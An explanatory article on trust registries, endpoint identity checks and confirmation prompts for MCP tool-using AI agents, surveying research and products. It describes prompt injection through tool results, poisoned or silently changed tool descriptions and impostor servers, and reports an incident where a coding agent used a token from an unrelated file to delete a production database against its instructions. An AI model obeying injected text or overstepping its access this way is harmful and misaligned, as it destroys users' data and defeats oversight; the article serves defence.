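# Trust registries for tool endpoints and developer confirmation prompts in AI agents

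## What are tool endpoints, trust registries and confirmation prompts?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, such as by reading files, running commands, querying a database or sending an email. The model acts by calling tools, which are functions that each have a name, a description and a list of parameters. To call a tool, the model outputs its name and a value for each parameter. Some tools are built into the program, but many more run on servers that other companies or individuals maintain. Programs commonly connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers.

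Some tool calls do damage, so somebody has to decide which ones go ahead. A trust registry is a stored record of which tools an agent may use, on whose behalf and under what conditions. A confirmation prompt is a question that blocks a call until a person approves or refuses it. That person is usually the developer, meaning whoever builds or runs the agent. A registry saves the developer from repeating the same decision, and a prompt covers calls that have no rule or whose rule is to ask.

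The host is the application the developer works in, such as a code editor or a chat program. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. (MCP's documents often use "client", the name of the connector inside the host.) A tool endpoint is a named tool together with the server that offers it, identified by the server's address or by the command that launches it on the developer's machine. The definition includes the server because tool names are unique only within one server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

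### The path of one call

As an example, consider a small test server that Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built in *When Neither Side Confirms*. It keeps a list of notes and offers one tool to list them and another, `delete_note`, to remove one. The user types, "Delete the note titled 'old draft'."

1. Before any of this, the developer has added the server to the host. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, description and parameters. A registry can already act here, if the host refuses to connect to an unlisted server or hides some of its tools from the model.
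2. The host gives the model the user's request along with the tool definitions. The model outputs `delete_note` with the title "old draft". The note is still there. So far the call is only text inside the host.
3. The host compares the call with its stored rules. An allow rule lets it run, a deny rule refuses it, and an ask rule puts a confirmation prompt in front of the developer. This is the main checkpoint.
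4. The host sends `tools/call` to the server. From now on only the server can hold the call back, either by refusing it or by putting its own question to the user.
5. The server deletes the note and returns a result. The host passes the result to the model, which may then call another tool, and the loop starts again.

MCP does not supply the check in step 3, so the makers of each host have to build it themselves. Microsoft introduced a toolkit for this purpose in April 2026 and described the gap as a missing checkpoint, since nothing in the protocol determines before a call runs whether the agent may call that tool with those arguments at that time.

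Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) define the check formally in *Options, Not Clicks*. At each step $t$, the host produces a decision $\theta_t \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{DENY}, \text{ASK}\}$ from three inputs: the call $c_t$ (the tool and its arguments), the current policy $\pi$ (the stored rules), and the history of the user's earlier answers. Their safety condition is that the host never outputs ALLOW for a call that $\pi$ does not cover, so it must ask or refuse instead. Their second goal is to output ASK as rarely as possible. The two goals compete, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from trying to meet both.

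The server's question in step 4 is called elicitation. A server cannot reach the user directly, so it replies to the call with a request for input. The host displays the question, then sends the call again with the answer attached. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the dialog. The host must declare with each request that it supports elicitation, and a server may not send the question to a host that has not done so.

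A server that can't ask for confirmation before a deletion can fail closed, which means refusing because it can't make the required check, or fail open, which means going ahead anyway. Yao and colleagues found a database server whose drop-database tool asks for confirmation if the host can relay the question and deletes without asking if it can't. Another server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default on the stated ground that hosts gate destructive calls themselves. If a host neither relays questions nor gates destructive calls, both servers will by default carry out those calls without asking anyone.

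Some servers use a parameter such as `confirm=true` instead of asking a question. This is not a confirmation prompt because the model can set the parameter itself, so Yao and colleagues count only decisions that come from outside the model. They define a tool as destructive if at least one possible call to it can permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, transfer money or execute any command it receives.

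A host may decide when to ask for confirmation by checking tool annotations, which are labels a server gives its own tools. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) describe four true-or-false hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. By default, a tool with no labels is treated as one that writes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside parties. A host would typically skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show one for a destructive tool.

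A server's operator can falsely label a file-deleting tool "read-only". Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it cannot trust. The specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Skipping a confirmation prompt because of a label therefore makes sense only if some record, such as a trust registry, already shows that the server can be trusted.

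### Three things called a registry

People in this field use "registry" for at least three different records, and a statement that is true of one can be badly wrong about another.

MCP's official registry is a public catalogue meant to help people find servers. Yao and colleagues counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in it. A listing should not be taken as an endorsement. Microsoft's list of known attacks includes servers whose names differ by a letter or so from that of a popular server, and these do harm when people find them.

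An organisation's list of permitted servers serves a different purpose. An administrator writes it to set which servers the staff's agents may connect to. Its characteristic failure is the "shadow" server, which someone connects without registering. Microsoft rates its own toolkit's coverage of that risk as only partial. A list can govern only connections made through software that checks it.

The host's local record of past approvals is the most personal of these registries and probably the one used to decide the most calls. When a developer clicks "always allow", the host stores a standing permission, which also covers later calls. In the automatic-review mode of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, calls on the stored allowlist run immediately, while the rest go to a sandbox or to further review. The record can leave out limits the developer had in mind. Li and colleagues give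 the case of a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for pricing data and clicks "always allow" on the search tool. When the agent later searches the user's whole home directory, the host runs that search too, because it stored the tool's name and not the folder.

A per-endpoint trust registry gives each tool endpoint its own entry, which records a decision and its conditions. The term describes a design and is not the name of a standard. MCP defines no such registry and, as Li and colleagues note, has no way to limit consent to particular parameters or revoke it later. A team that wants one has to build it, normally by combining an organisation's list with the host's local record.

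### Why a call may be unwanted

The most obvious cause is that the agent misreads the task. For example, the user wants an old draft deleted, and the agent deletes the wrong draft. A related but separate cause is that the agent understands the task but takes a further step that nobody asked for.

Prompt injection is an attack from outside, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues had the note-listing tool return the titles followed by a line telling the agent to delete "tax records 2025" as well, and four of the five models they tried did so in at least some runs. The attack was in the returned data; the user, the host and the server's code were not malicious. The damage also depends on what else the agent can reach. MCP's maintainers cite a demonstration in which a malicious calendar entry became dangerous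 because the same session included a tool for running code, and they conclude that risk is a property of the whole session, not of any single server.

The server itself may also be malicious, or become so. Its operator can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it makes any call. The operator can also change the description after the developer has approved the tool. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes such an attack. The host loads the new description without prompting again, and the model follows it and leaks the developer's private login key. The operator of a remote server can change the description at any time, whereas a server installed on the developer's machine changes only with a software update.

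A registry is a better defence than a confirmation prompt against a bad server, because a developer looking at one plausible call is unlikely to notice that its provider is an impostor. A registry does little against a misread task, excess initiative or injected text, because the harmful call then goes to a server that belongs on the list. The research focuses more on these three causes. Yao and colleagues assume an honest server, and Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their threat model, so neither set of results carries over to hostile servers.

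In an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, an AI agent took too much initiative and nothing stopped it. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, and had run into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes, Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and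 confessed in writing’* reported. The volume held live data, so PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the same mechanism. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion made through the website could be undone within 48 hours. Railway recovered the database, although early press reports said that months of data were permanently lost. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and announced the change on 1 May (Railway, 2026).

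A trust registry would probably not have stopped the agent. The agent sent a command-line request straight to Railway's web address instead of using an MCP tool, so a registry of MCP servers would not have covered it. A registry of web addresses would very likely have listed Railway as trusted, because PocketOS ran its product there. A confirmation prompt had a better chance. *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, describes a mode that asks before every command and another that runs everything, but it is unclear which mode PocketOS had on. Even with a prompt, the developer would have seen the word `volumeDelete` next to an opaque identifier, with no sign that it belonged to production.

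The agent's written instructions did not prevent the deletion, although they told it never to run destructive version-control commands unless the user explicitly requested them. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a much-quoted confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request itself is solid evidence, but the confession is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a fluent account of its motives whether or not the account is true.

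### What the MCP specification asks for

The tools page of the current MCP revision, dated 28 July 2026, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. It recommends that applications make clear which tools are available to the model, show a visible sign when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts. It also recommends that the host prompt for confirmation on sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks.

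Under the convention that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows, words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal meaning only in capitals. MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The overview for this revision contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with a lowercase "must". By the document's own convention, this sentence is not a formal requirement, although Li and colleagues read it as one. The capitalized wording on the tools page is only a recommendation. A host MUST distrust annotations from untrusted servers, and a host that relays a server's question MUST give the user a clear way to decline, but the host decides whether the user gets a question at all.

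The same overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", a sentence that already appeared in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of the previous November. This is because the server receives a tool name and some arguments but, as Yao and colleagues observe, cannot detect whether the host prompted anyone, so a call that a developer reviewed looks the same to the server as one that nobody saw.

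A firm requirement for confirmation would rule out agents that run overnight unattended. The protocol's maintainers also report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Still, the recommendation has had limited effect on defaults. Of the 41 open-source hosts and development kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 have no approval step unless someone adds one.

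## What must a registry record to recognise the same endpoint again?

A stored approval is useful only if the host can tell, on the next call, that it has reached the endpoint the developer approved. An operator can keep a server's name and change everything else, so the fields in the registry entry determine which changes the host can detect.

### A sample entry

Suppose a team wants its agents to use a published notes server that runs on each developer's machine and offers tools like those in the earlier example. The team's entry might look like this (the names and values are fictional):

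| Field | Example value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Server identity | `npx notes-server@1.4.2`, published by Example Notes | The host starts the server with this command and no other |
| Permitted tools | `list_notes` (allow), `delete_note` (ask) | The host refuses every other tool on the server |
| Version | 1.4.2 | A different release needs a new decision |
| Definition hash | `list_notes`: 5b81…; `delete_note`: 9f2c… | The host compares these with the definitions it receives |
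| Credential scope | Read and delete notes, nothing else | Limits the damage from a stolen or misused token |
| Approver | R. Okafor, platform team | Someone to ask about the decision |
| Approval date | 3 November 2026 | Ties the entry to a particular review |
| Expiry | 1 February 2027 | The entry lapses unless someone renews it |
| Revocation status | Active | An administrator can switch the entry off early |

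The command in the first row downloads release 1.4.2 of a package and starts it. The entry for a remote server would have a web address there instead. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, in this case a tool's name, description and parameters. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

The registry entry lists permitted tools so that approving a server does not mean approving everything on it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts from this problem. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server, but a host that simply connects gives the model every tool the server offers, including any that Google adds later. In Metere's design, the entry holds a closed list of tools, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`, and the host refuses any other tool before sending any data.

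The credential scope field would have mattered most in the PocketOS deletion. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, keep the credential itself out of the registry. Their sample entry, for a text summariser, has a placeholder in place of the key. A separate service supplies a short-lived key once the agent has permission to make the call.

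### Trust on first use

When a host first connects to a server, it has no record to compare the server with. A common solution is trust on first use, in which the host shows the user what the server has supplied, saves it if the user approves, and checks every later connection against the saved copy. SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote computers, handles a new machine's key this way. This method detects later changes well, but it can't detect a server that was bad from the start, so if the user approves an impostor, the host will keep recognising it as the approved server.

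A user asked to approve a server has very little to go on, because the server's operator wrote the name, the description and the claimed publisher, and an impostor can copy all of them. The hardest case is an agent that searches a public registry in the middle of a task and finds a server its user has never heard of. South (2025) describes this case in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, and suggests that the agent pause and send the approval request to a device the user trusts. That makes it more likely that the right person answers, but this person still knows nothing about the server.

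Looking a server up in the public MCP registry gives a host only limited help in recognising it again. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the registry in August 2026, covered 72,606 version records. Of these, 73.1% declared a package and 35.9% a remote address, but none contained the server's tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. A host can therefore confirm that it has the listed package or address, but it can't compare the tool descriptions it receives with a published copy.

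### Impostors and tools that change

Narajala and colleagues define tool squatting as the deceptive registration or representation of a tool, by analogy with registering web domains that resemble a famous company's. A squatter wants the user or the model to pick its tool instead of the real one, so the danger is greatest when they first encounter it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, call an impostor tool "tool poisoning", but other researchers use that term for instructions hidden in a tool's description.

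The other threat is a tool that changes after approval, often called a rug pull. The operator, or an intruder on the operator's server, may rewrite the description, as in Schneider's example, or keep it and change the program behind it. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper program that at first only downloads pictures and later also searches the user's documents. Honest operators also change their tools often, and the host may not be able to tell an honest update from a malicious one.

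The coding agent Cursor had this weakness. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites an August 2025 Cursor security advisory, which disclosed that a modified server definition could bypass manual re-approval. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

### What the trust attaches to

Let $K(s)$ stand for whatever the registry records about a server $s$. The host accepts the server today if

$$K(s_{\text{today}}) = K(s_{\text{approved}}).$$

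The host will miss any change that leaves $K$ the same, however carefully it compares the two values. The main candidates for $K$ are the display name, the web address, the launch command with the package version, the hash of the definition, a definition signed by its publisher, and the server's observed behaviour.

Consider three changes to the notes server after the team has approved it.

- **New description.** The text that describes `delete_note` to the model changes.
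- **New launch command.** Someone edits the host's settings, and the entry called "notes" now starts a different package, which offers the same tools with the same descriptions.
- **New code behind the same description.** `delete_note` now erases the note's backups as well. Its name, description and version number are what they were. This can happen to a package with a fixed version, because the package may load other packages or get its answers from an online service.

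| What the registry records | New description | New launch command | New code, same description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Web address (remote servers) | Missed | Not applicable, but a new address shows up | Missed |
| Launch command and package version | Missed, unless the version changes too | Detected | Missed, unless the version changes too |
| Hash of the definition | Detected | Missed | Missed |
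| Signed definition | Detected | Missed, if the new package supplies a copy of the signed text | Mostly missed |
| Observed behaviour | Missed | Detected if the tested answers differ | Detected if the tests reach the change |

The display name is worthless as a key, although it is what people see. The sample entry combines the launch command, the version and the hash, which covers the first two changes. The last column is harder to cover. For a local server, the team could also hash the installed files, including those of every package the server loads. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a secure version of MCP, calls for such fingerprints when someone registers an agent. But nobody outside can hash the code on a remote server, and a local server with unchanged files may still depend on a remote service that has changed.

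### Who vouches for the server?

Because the user knows so little about a server at first contact, several designs have someone else vouch for it. The most familiar choice is an administrator. Narajala and colleagues call their version a zero-trust registry, meaning that the system checks every request regardless of where it comes from.

1. An administrator registers the tool, with its address, parameters, version and software dependencies. The administrator also registers each agent, with the tools it may use.
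2. An agent that needs a tool logs in to the registry under its own identity. Its search results contain only tools it might be allowed to use.
3. The agent requests access. The registry checks the agent's profile and then a policy, which can set permitted hours, a daily limit on requests and a minimum trust score for the tool.
4. If the request passes, a credential service issues a short-lived key for that tool and operation.
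5. The key expires by itself. If the administrator deactivates the tool's entry, its keys become invalid at once.

This should stop an outsider from listing a fake tool, since outsiders can't list anything. It does much less against a malicious insider. In one of the two attacks Narajala and colleagues work through, a rogue administrator registers a fake code analyser, yet their stated limitations include the assumption that the administrator is trustworthy. They mention approval by two people as an option, but it seems essential against this attack.

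The trust score is also weaker than its name suggests, because its inputs measure maintenance. They include how current the version is, whether its dependencies have known vulnerabilities and how promptly the vendor fixes them. A squatter who keeps the software up to date could score very well. The sample entry has a score of 92, on a scale that can run from 0 to 100, but Narajala and colleagues leave the formula and weights to future work. They also defer testing the system against simulated squatting, so there is no measured evidence that it works.

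ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, relies on the tool's publisher instead. The publisher signs each definition with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the text came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered it since. When a definition arrives, the host takes these steps:

1. Check the signature, and reject the tool if it is invalid.
2. Look for an earlier approval. If there is none, ask the user.
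3. If the user approved the same version before, compare the hash of the new text with the stored one. If they differ, ask again.
4. If the version is newer, ask again. If it is older, log a warning and follow local policy.
5. Store the version, the hash and the permissions that the user has approved.

By the third step, the signature has been verified, so a different hash means that the publisher, or a thief with its key, changed the text without changing the version number. Bhatt and colleagues log this as tampering but still let the user approve it. A stricter host would reject the change, since an honest publisher can always issue a new version.

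Signing the definition makes it very hard to pass off a tool as another company's, if the host has the right public key. It does not detect the change in the wallpaper example, where the operator changes the program but not its definition, so the signature and the hash both still match. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by including a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it gives. This detects new code only if the contract changes too, and a program can start reading someone's documents without changing its contract. They published working code to show that ETDI is feasible, but no evaluation.

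In Metere's attested admission, a signer vouches for the whole server. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, and the host reads it before making any call. The host checks that the document is for an MCP server and carries a signature, that the signer's key is on the host's own list and has not expired, and that this signer may vouch for the level of sensitive data the server claims to be cleared for. It then verifies the signature, checks that the level is high enough for the task, and, if the document lists web addresses, checks that they cover the one in use. In strict mode the host refuses the server at the first failure, while in permissive mode it only warns. After admission, the closed list of tools applies to every call.

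Metere's tests of this were more thorough than those of the other proposals that rely on someone vouching. All 48 automated tests passed. In 31 of them, the host refused a disguised or misspelt tool name. In another 14, it accepted the two valid signed documents and refused the twelve invalid ones. Metere then used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks in bulk. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents without sending anything over the network.

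The large numbers add little evidence, because a program that accepts only exact matches will refuse the 27,000th wrong name for the same reason as the first, and the model had no key to forge a signature with. The campaign is a good check for programming errors. More usefully, the tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, in which the host did not check that a valid document belonged to the address that supplied it. Signed definitions have the same problem when a new package supplies a copy of the signed text.

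Adoption is the practical obstacle because public servers, including Google's, do not publish these documents. For Gmail, the host instead relies on a locally signed file that names the server and its permitted tools. In a test against the live Gmail server, one permitted tool went through and one unlisted tool was refused. Metere also states that admission establishes who runs the server at connection time. The document remains valid if the operator later changes what an approved tool does.

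### Judging a server by what it does

Code that changes behind a fixed description leaves no trace in the description, so the host has to look at what the server does. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, adjust trust as experience with a server accumulates. Before the first real use, their system makes trial calls with made-up arguments, and a language model judges whether each result fits the tool's description. The system rejects the server if the share of bad verdicts,

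$$S_{\text{deny}} = \frac{\text{number of trial calls judged malicious or inconsistent}}{\text{number of trial calls}},$$

exceeds a threshold. A server that passes runs inside a restricted environment, with access only to specified files and network addresses, while the system records what it does. Later, at regular intervals, the model compares recent calls with an early baseline and looks for drift.

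Unlike a hash, the trial calls give the host some evidence at first contact. Zhou and colleagues tested the system with six models on 76 malicious servers from six collections. The agents resisted an average of 10.05% of the attacks without the system and 95.30% with it.

One of the collections contained 16 patterns in which a server turns malicious after a harmless start. Unprotected agents resisted none of them. With MCPShield, agents resisted 78.54% to 97.50% on average, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the restricted environment caught more of these attacks than the trial calls did, which makes sense because a server that waits before misbehaving will behave well in a trial.

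The system wrongly flagged between 2.35% of harmless servers (with GPT-4o mini) and 29.41% (with Qwen3-235B), according to Zhou and colleagues' own table, although they write that it avoids false alarms. The harmless set was small, probably 17 servers, judging by the percentages. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume it. The trial calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary interaction with the server, which matters less if the agent goes on using the server. The tests covered servers running on the user's own machine, where the host can monitor files and network traffic as well as replies, whereas only the replies are visible to it with a remote server.

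Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, dispense with the judge and compare a tool with its own past. When a team admits a tool, the system sends it up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the answers after removing details such as timestamps that vary anyway. Later it picks $m$ of these probes in secret, sends them again and scores each answer from 0 (the same as before) to 1 (completely different). It accepts the tool if the average

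$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

stays below a threshold, which has to allow for the tool's normal variation.

How many probes does this take? If a changed tool gives wrong answers on a fraction $\varphi$ of inputs, the chance that at least one of $m$ random probes reveals it is $1-(1-\varphi)^m$. With $\varphi = 0.15$ and eight probes this comes to 0.73, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.73 on a live server. If several candidates claim to be the approved tool, the system picks the one closest to the stored answers. It picks correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

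$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\gamma$ is the gap between the average score of the real tool and that of the nearest impostor. For two candidates and a 5% risk of error, a gap of 0.5 requires 36 probes and a gap of 0.1 requires 877. Extra impostors add little to the number of probes, because $N$ sits inside a logarithm. Subtle impostors add a great deal.

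Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a working agent. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use live MCP servers, and replaced four servers with altered versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. Without checks, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could verify returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With the full set of probes, this fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and 9 tasks. The system refused 102 calls with the altered servers and none with the genuine ones. The benchmark rated every task a success in every condition, so its success rate did not reveal the wrong values.

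Two tools accounted for all the remaining wrong values. One works on stored data that the probes never created, so the real and altered versions both reported that the data did not exist. The other accepted only seven distinct probes, and none touched the altered part. More probes from the same set would not have helped in either case. The full check used about 500 probe calls per decision. A simpler rule, which counts any difference as a complete mismatch, did about as well (22 wrong values, 8 tasks) with at most 32 calls, although it works poorly for tools whose answers vary naturally.

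The host can't probe `delete_note` on real notes, so it needs a disposable copy of the notes server that it can reset. ProbeID also passes an altered tool that returns the right answer while sending the notes to a stranger, because the answers still match. And it can't help at first contact, because its stored answers are only as trustworthy as the tool was on the day of admission.

Chen and colleagues sent the same probes to 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks, with every server's version fixed. Seven tools changed their answers. Three were weather tools, whose answers changed with the weather. One recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted until, by day 55, they were completely different from the originals. The other three changed after the same versions were reinstalled, because the servers depended on a library whose version was not fixed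 and whose error messages had changed. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. A fixed version number is therefore only weak evidence that a tool will keep behaving the same way, and if its behaviour does change, that is only weak evidence of an attack.

### When should an approval lapse?

An entry can end in three ways: it expires, someone revokes it, or the endpoint changes and the host asks for a new decision.

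Expiry is the simplest, but it doesn't reveal code changes. When the sample entry lapses in February, the approver will see the same command and descriptions as in November, even if the code behind them has changed. Expiry works well for removing entries that nobody uses any more, because nobody renews them.

Revocation deals with problems such as a leaked key. Hou and colleagues include it in their Trusted Component Registry, which is meant to prevent entries from being registered once and never updated. A significant change to a component triggers an update of its record and, if necessary, new credentials. The registry can lock a component's account after misbehaviour or a leak. They support the design with worked examples, not measurements. In Metere's system, a signer's key can have an expiry date, but the system still lacks a separate expiry date for the signed document and an online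 channel for announcing that a key has been compromised.

Switching off the entry may not be enough, because credentials already issued can outlive it. South notes that an agent may have passed its authority on to other agents, with no immediate way to recall it. One remedy is to limit a credential by number of uses as well as by time, so that a key limited to ten calls can be misused at most ten times, even if it is revoked late. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from deleting its identity and privileges, because a revoked identity that stays registered remains a dormant threat. The same distinction makes sense for tool entries.

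Asking for re-approval after every update could produce too many requests, and South warns that people who see too many start approving them by reflex. The number of requests would depend on how often servers change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the public MCP registry for 89 days and found that the description text had changed for 3.3% of servers after 30 days, and the wider set of registry descriptors for about 19% after 89 days. If these rates held for a developer with 20 approved servers, prompting only for changed descriptions would produce less than one prompt a month, and prompting for any changed descriptor would produce about four in three months. Renewing all 20 entries every 90 days would produce 20 prompts in about the same period.

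These figures probably understate the burden of asking again. The registry's descriptions summarise whole servers, and it holds no tool definitions, so its data don't show how often those definitions change. A server with thirty tools has many more texts to edit than a single description. Still, judging from these figures, asking again when a hash changes seems manageable.

Watching only the servers that change most would miss most changes. If a security team rechecked the 5% of servers with the most past changes, it would catch only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions change next, and about 10% of all servers with a changed description, because about half of the changes occur on servers too new to have a history. Comparing hashes takes so little compute that the host can do it for every server at every connection and involve a person only when the hashes differ.

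Not every difference should trigger a prompt, though. Under ETDI's basic principle, any change to a definition requires a new version and therefore a new prompt, so a corrected spelling mistake would interrupt the developer just as a new permission would. A more sensible rule would be to ask at once about a new launch command, tool or parameter, or a wider permission, and to show the old and new text side by side. Wording changes alone are harder to classify, because a single added sentence can redirect the model. The host should also ask about these if the server can delete data or send messages. For a read-only server without access to private data, it could log the new wording for later review. Changed answers should be investigated before the host prompts the developer, because for all seven changes in Chen and colleagues' survey, a developer would have had to judge something that looked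 harmless and probably was.

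## Which registries and approval settings exist, and what do they control?

Existing products include all three kinds of registry: public catalogues, organisations' lists and hosts' local records. They record much less than the sample entry for the notes server does. Most identify a server by its address, its launch command or only its name, and few keep a hash of its tool definitions.

### Public registries

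The official MCP Registry launched in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still in preview at the end of November 2026. Each entry is a short file with the server's name, its package location or web address, and instructions for starting it. The server's code is stored elsewhere.

The registry checks whether a publisher controls the name it wants to use. As Model Context Protocol explains, someone logged in to GitHub as `alice` may publish names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation may publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's entries. A company can instead use names based on its web domain, such as `com.example/notes`. To do so, it puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website and signs its login with the matching private key. According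 to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, the publisher must also verify that it owns the package, and the registry restricts where packages may come from.

All this shows only that the publisher controls `example.com`, not that the domain belongs to the company the user has in mind or that the server is safe. The maintainers leave security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy their data. Model Context Protocol describes the moderation policy as "quite permissive". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all.

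The registry is also not involved in tool calls. Its maintainers intend it for marketplaces, which might copy the entries hourly and add ratings or checks. Model Context Protocol advises hosts not to read the registry directly. If the maintainers delete a malicious entry, a host that has already installed the server can keep using it.

Some other catalogues are more selective. Anthropic reviews software when it enters the company's directory and continues to review it afterwards, but says it does not security-audit any MCP server. Organisations can also publish catalogues in the official format. For example, a registry on the domain of the City and County of San Francisco lists a package of more than 30 servers for Amazon's cloud services and gives its version as "latest", so anyone who treats that listing as an approval also approves future releases.

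*ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026), a draft standard from April 2026, would put the registry on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Each entry has four fields: the address of the account that created it, a link to the tool's manifest (its published description), a hash of that manifest, and optionally a link to an access predicate, a program that decides who may call the tool.

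Anyone may add an entry. To prevent squatting, the manifest must be on the same web domain as the tool and must name the account entitled to register it. A host can compare the manifest with the hash on the chain. This detects tampering by outsiders, but the creator can replace the link and the hash at any time. Each replacement leaves a public record, which would make a rug pull visible to anyone who looked but would not prevent it. The creator can also remove the entry permanently, or suspend the tool by choosing a predicate that rejects everyone.

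The access predicate checks whether the caller qualifies to use the tool, for instance by holding a subscription. This protects the tool's owner, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust the tool.

### Lists that an organisation controls

Anthropic says that anyone who runs Claude Code, its coding agent, can connect any MCP server to it by default. An administrator can change this in three ways. The `managed-mcp.json` file gives everyone a fixed set of servers and blocks nearly all others. The `managedMcpServers` setting supplies servers but lets people add their own. A pair of lists, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, filters the servers that people add.

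Entries in these lists match a server by its address, launch command or name. Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control, because users choose the names and can call any server `github`. Once the allowlist contains an address rule, every remote server it filters must match an address, and once it contains a command rule, every local server it filters must match a command.

The stricter rules have gaps too. A command has to match exactly, argument by argument, but Claude Code doesn't compare its environment variables. Some of these change what code a program loads at startup. An address rule for `https://staging.example.com/*` applies only to the standard port, so a denylist with this rule wouldn't block the same server on port 8443.

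The lists combine in a way that may surprise an administrator. Let $A_o$ and $A_u$ be the sets of servers that match the organisation's and the user's allowlists, and let $D_o$ and $D_u$ be the same for the denylists. Of the servers that users add, Claude Code by default permits

$$(A_o \cup A_u) \setminus (D_o \cup D_u).$$

A user can therefore widen the organisation's allowlist by writing their own. If the administrator also sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, the permitted set shrinks to $A_o \setminus (D_o \cup D_u)$, and users can only narrow it. In both cases, built-in servers and most servers that the organisation supplies bypass the allowlist. A server blocked by a policy may disappear from the user's session without an explanation.

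VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gets its organisational controls largely through its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot. In the older control, an administrator enters the address of the organisation's own registry and chooses "Registry only". This setting should stop unlisted servers from running, but GitHub notes that it can't yet prevent developers from installing them. The setting identifies local servers by an ID, which must match the one in the registry exactly. GitHub extended the setting to Copilot's command-line version in April (*Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists*, 2026).

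GitHub introduced a stronger control in August 2026 (*MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*), which uses the same two list names and three kinds of match as Claude Code. Since version 1.145 of VS Code, this allowlist overrides the registry, so VS Code blocks a server that is only in the registry and permits one that is only on the allowlist (Microsoft, *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*).

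If VS Code has no stored copy of the registry policy and its first attempt to fetch one fails, it enforces none of the policy's restrictions. This could happen on a new laptop with a bad connection. Microsoft recommends a separate policy on the device itself for restrictions that must always hold.

VS Code can also run agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these can't enforce Copilot's rules, so VS Code disables them by default wherever an organisation's Copilot settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can allow these agents, but they run without Copilot's controls on servers and permissions.

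Another approach is to put a gateway between the agents and the tools. This server receives every tool call and forwards only those that pass its checks, so the rules don't depend on which host a developer uses. In *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a gateway, along with a registry entry for each tool that records its version, permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date.

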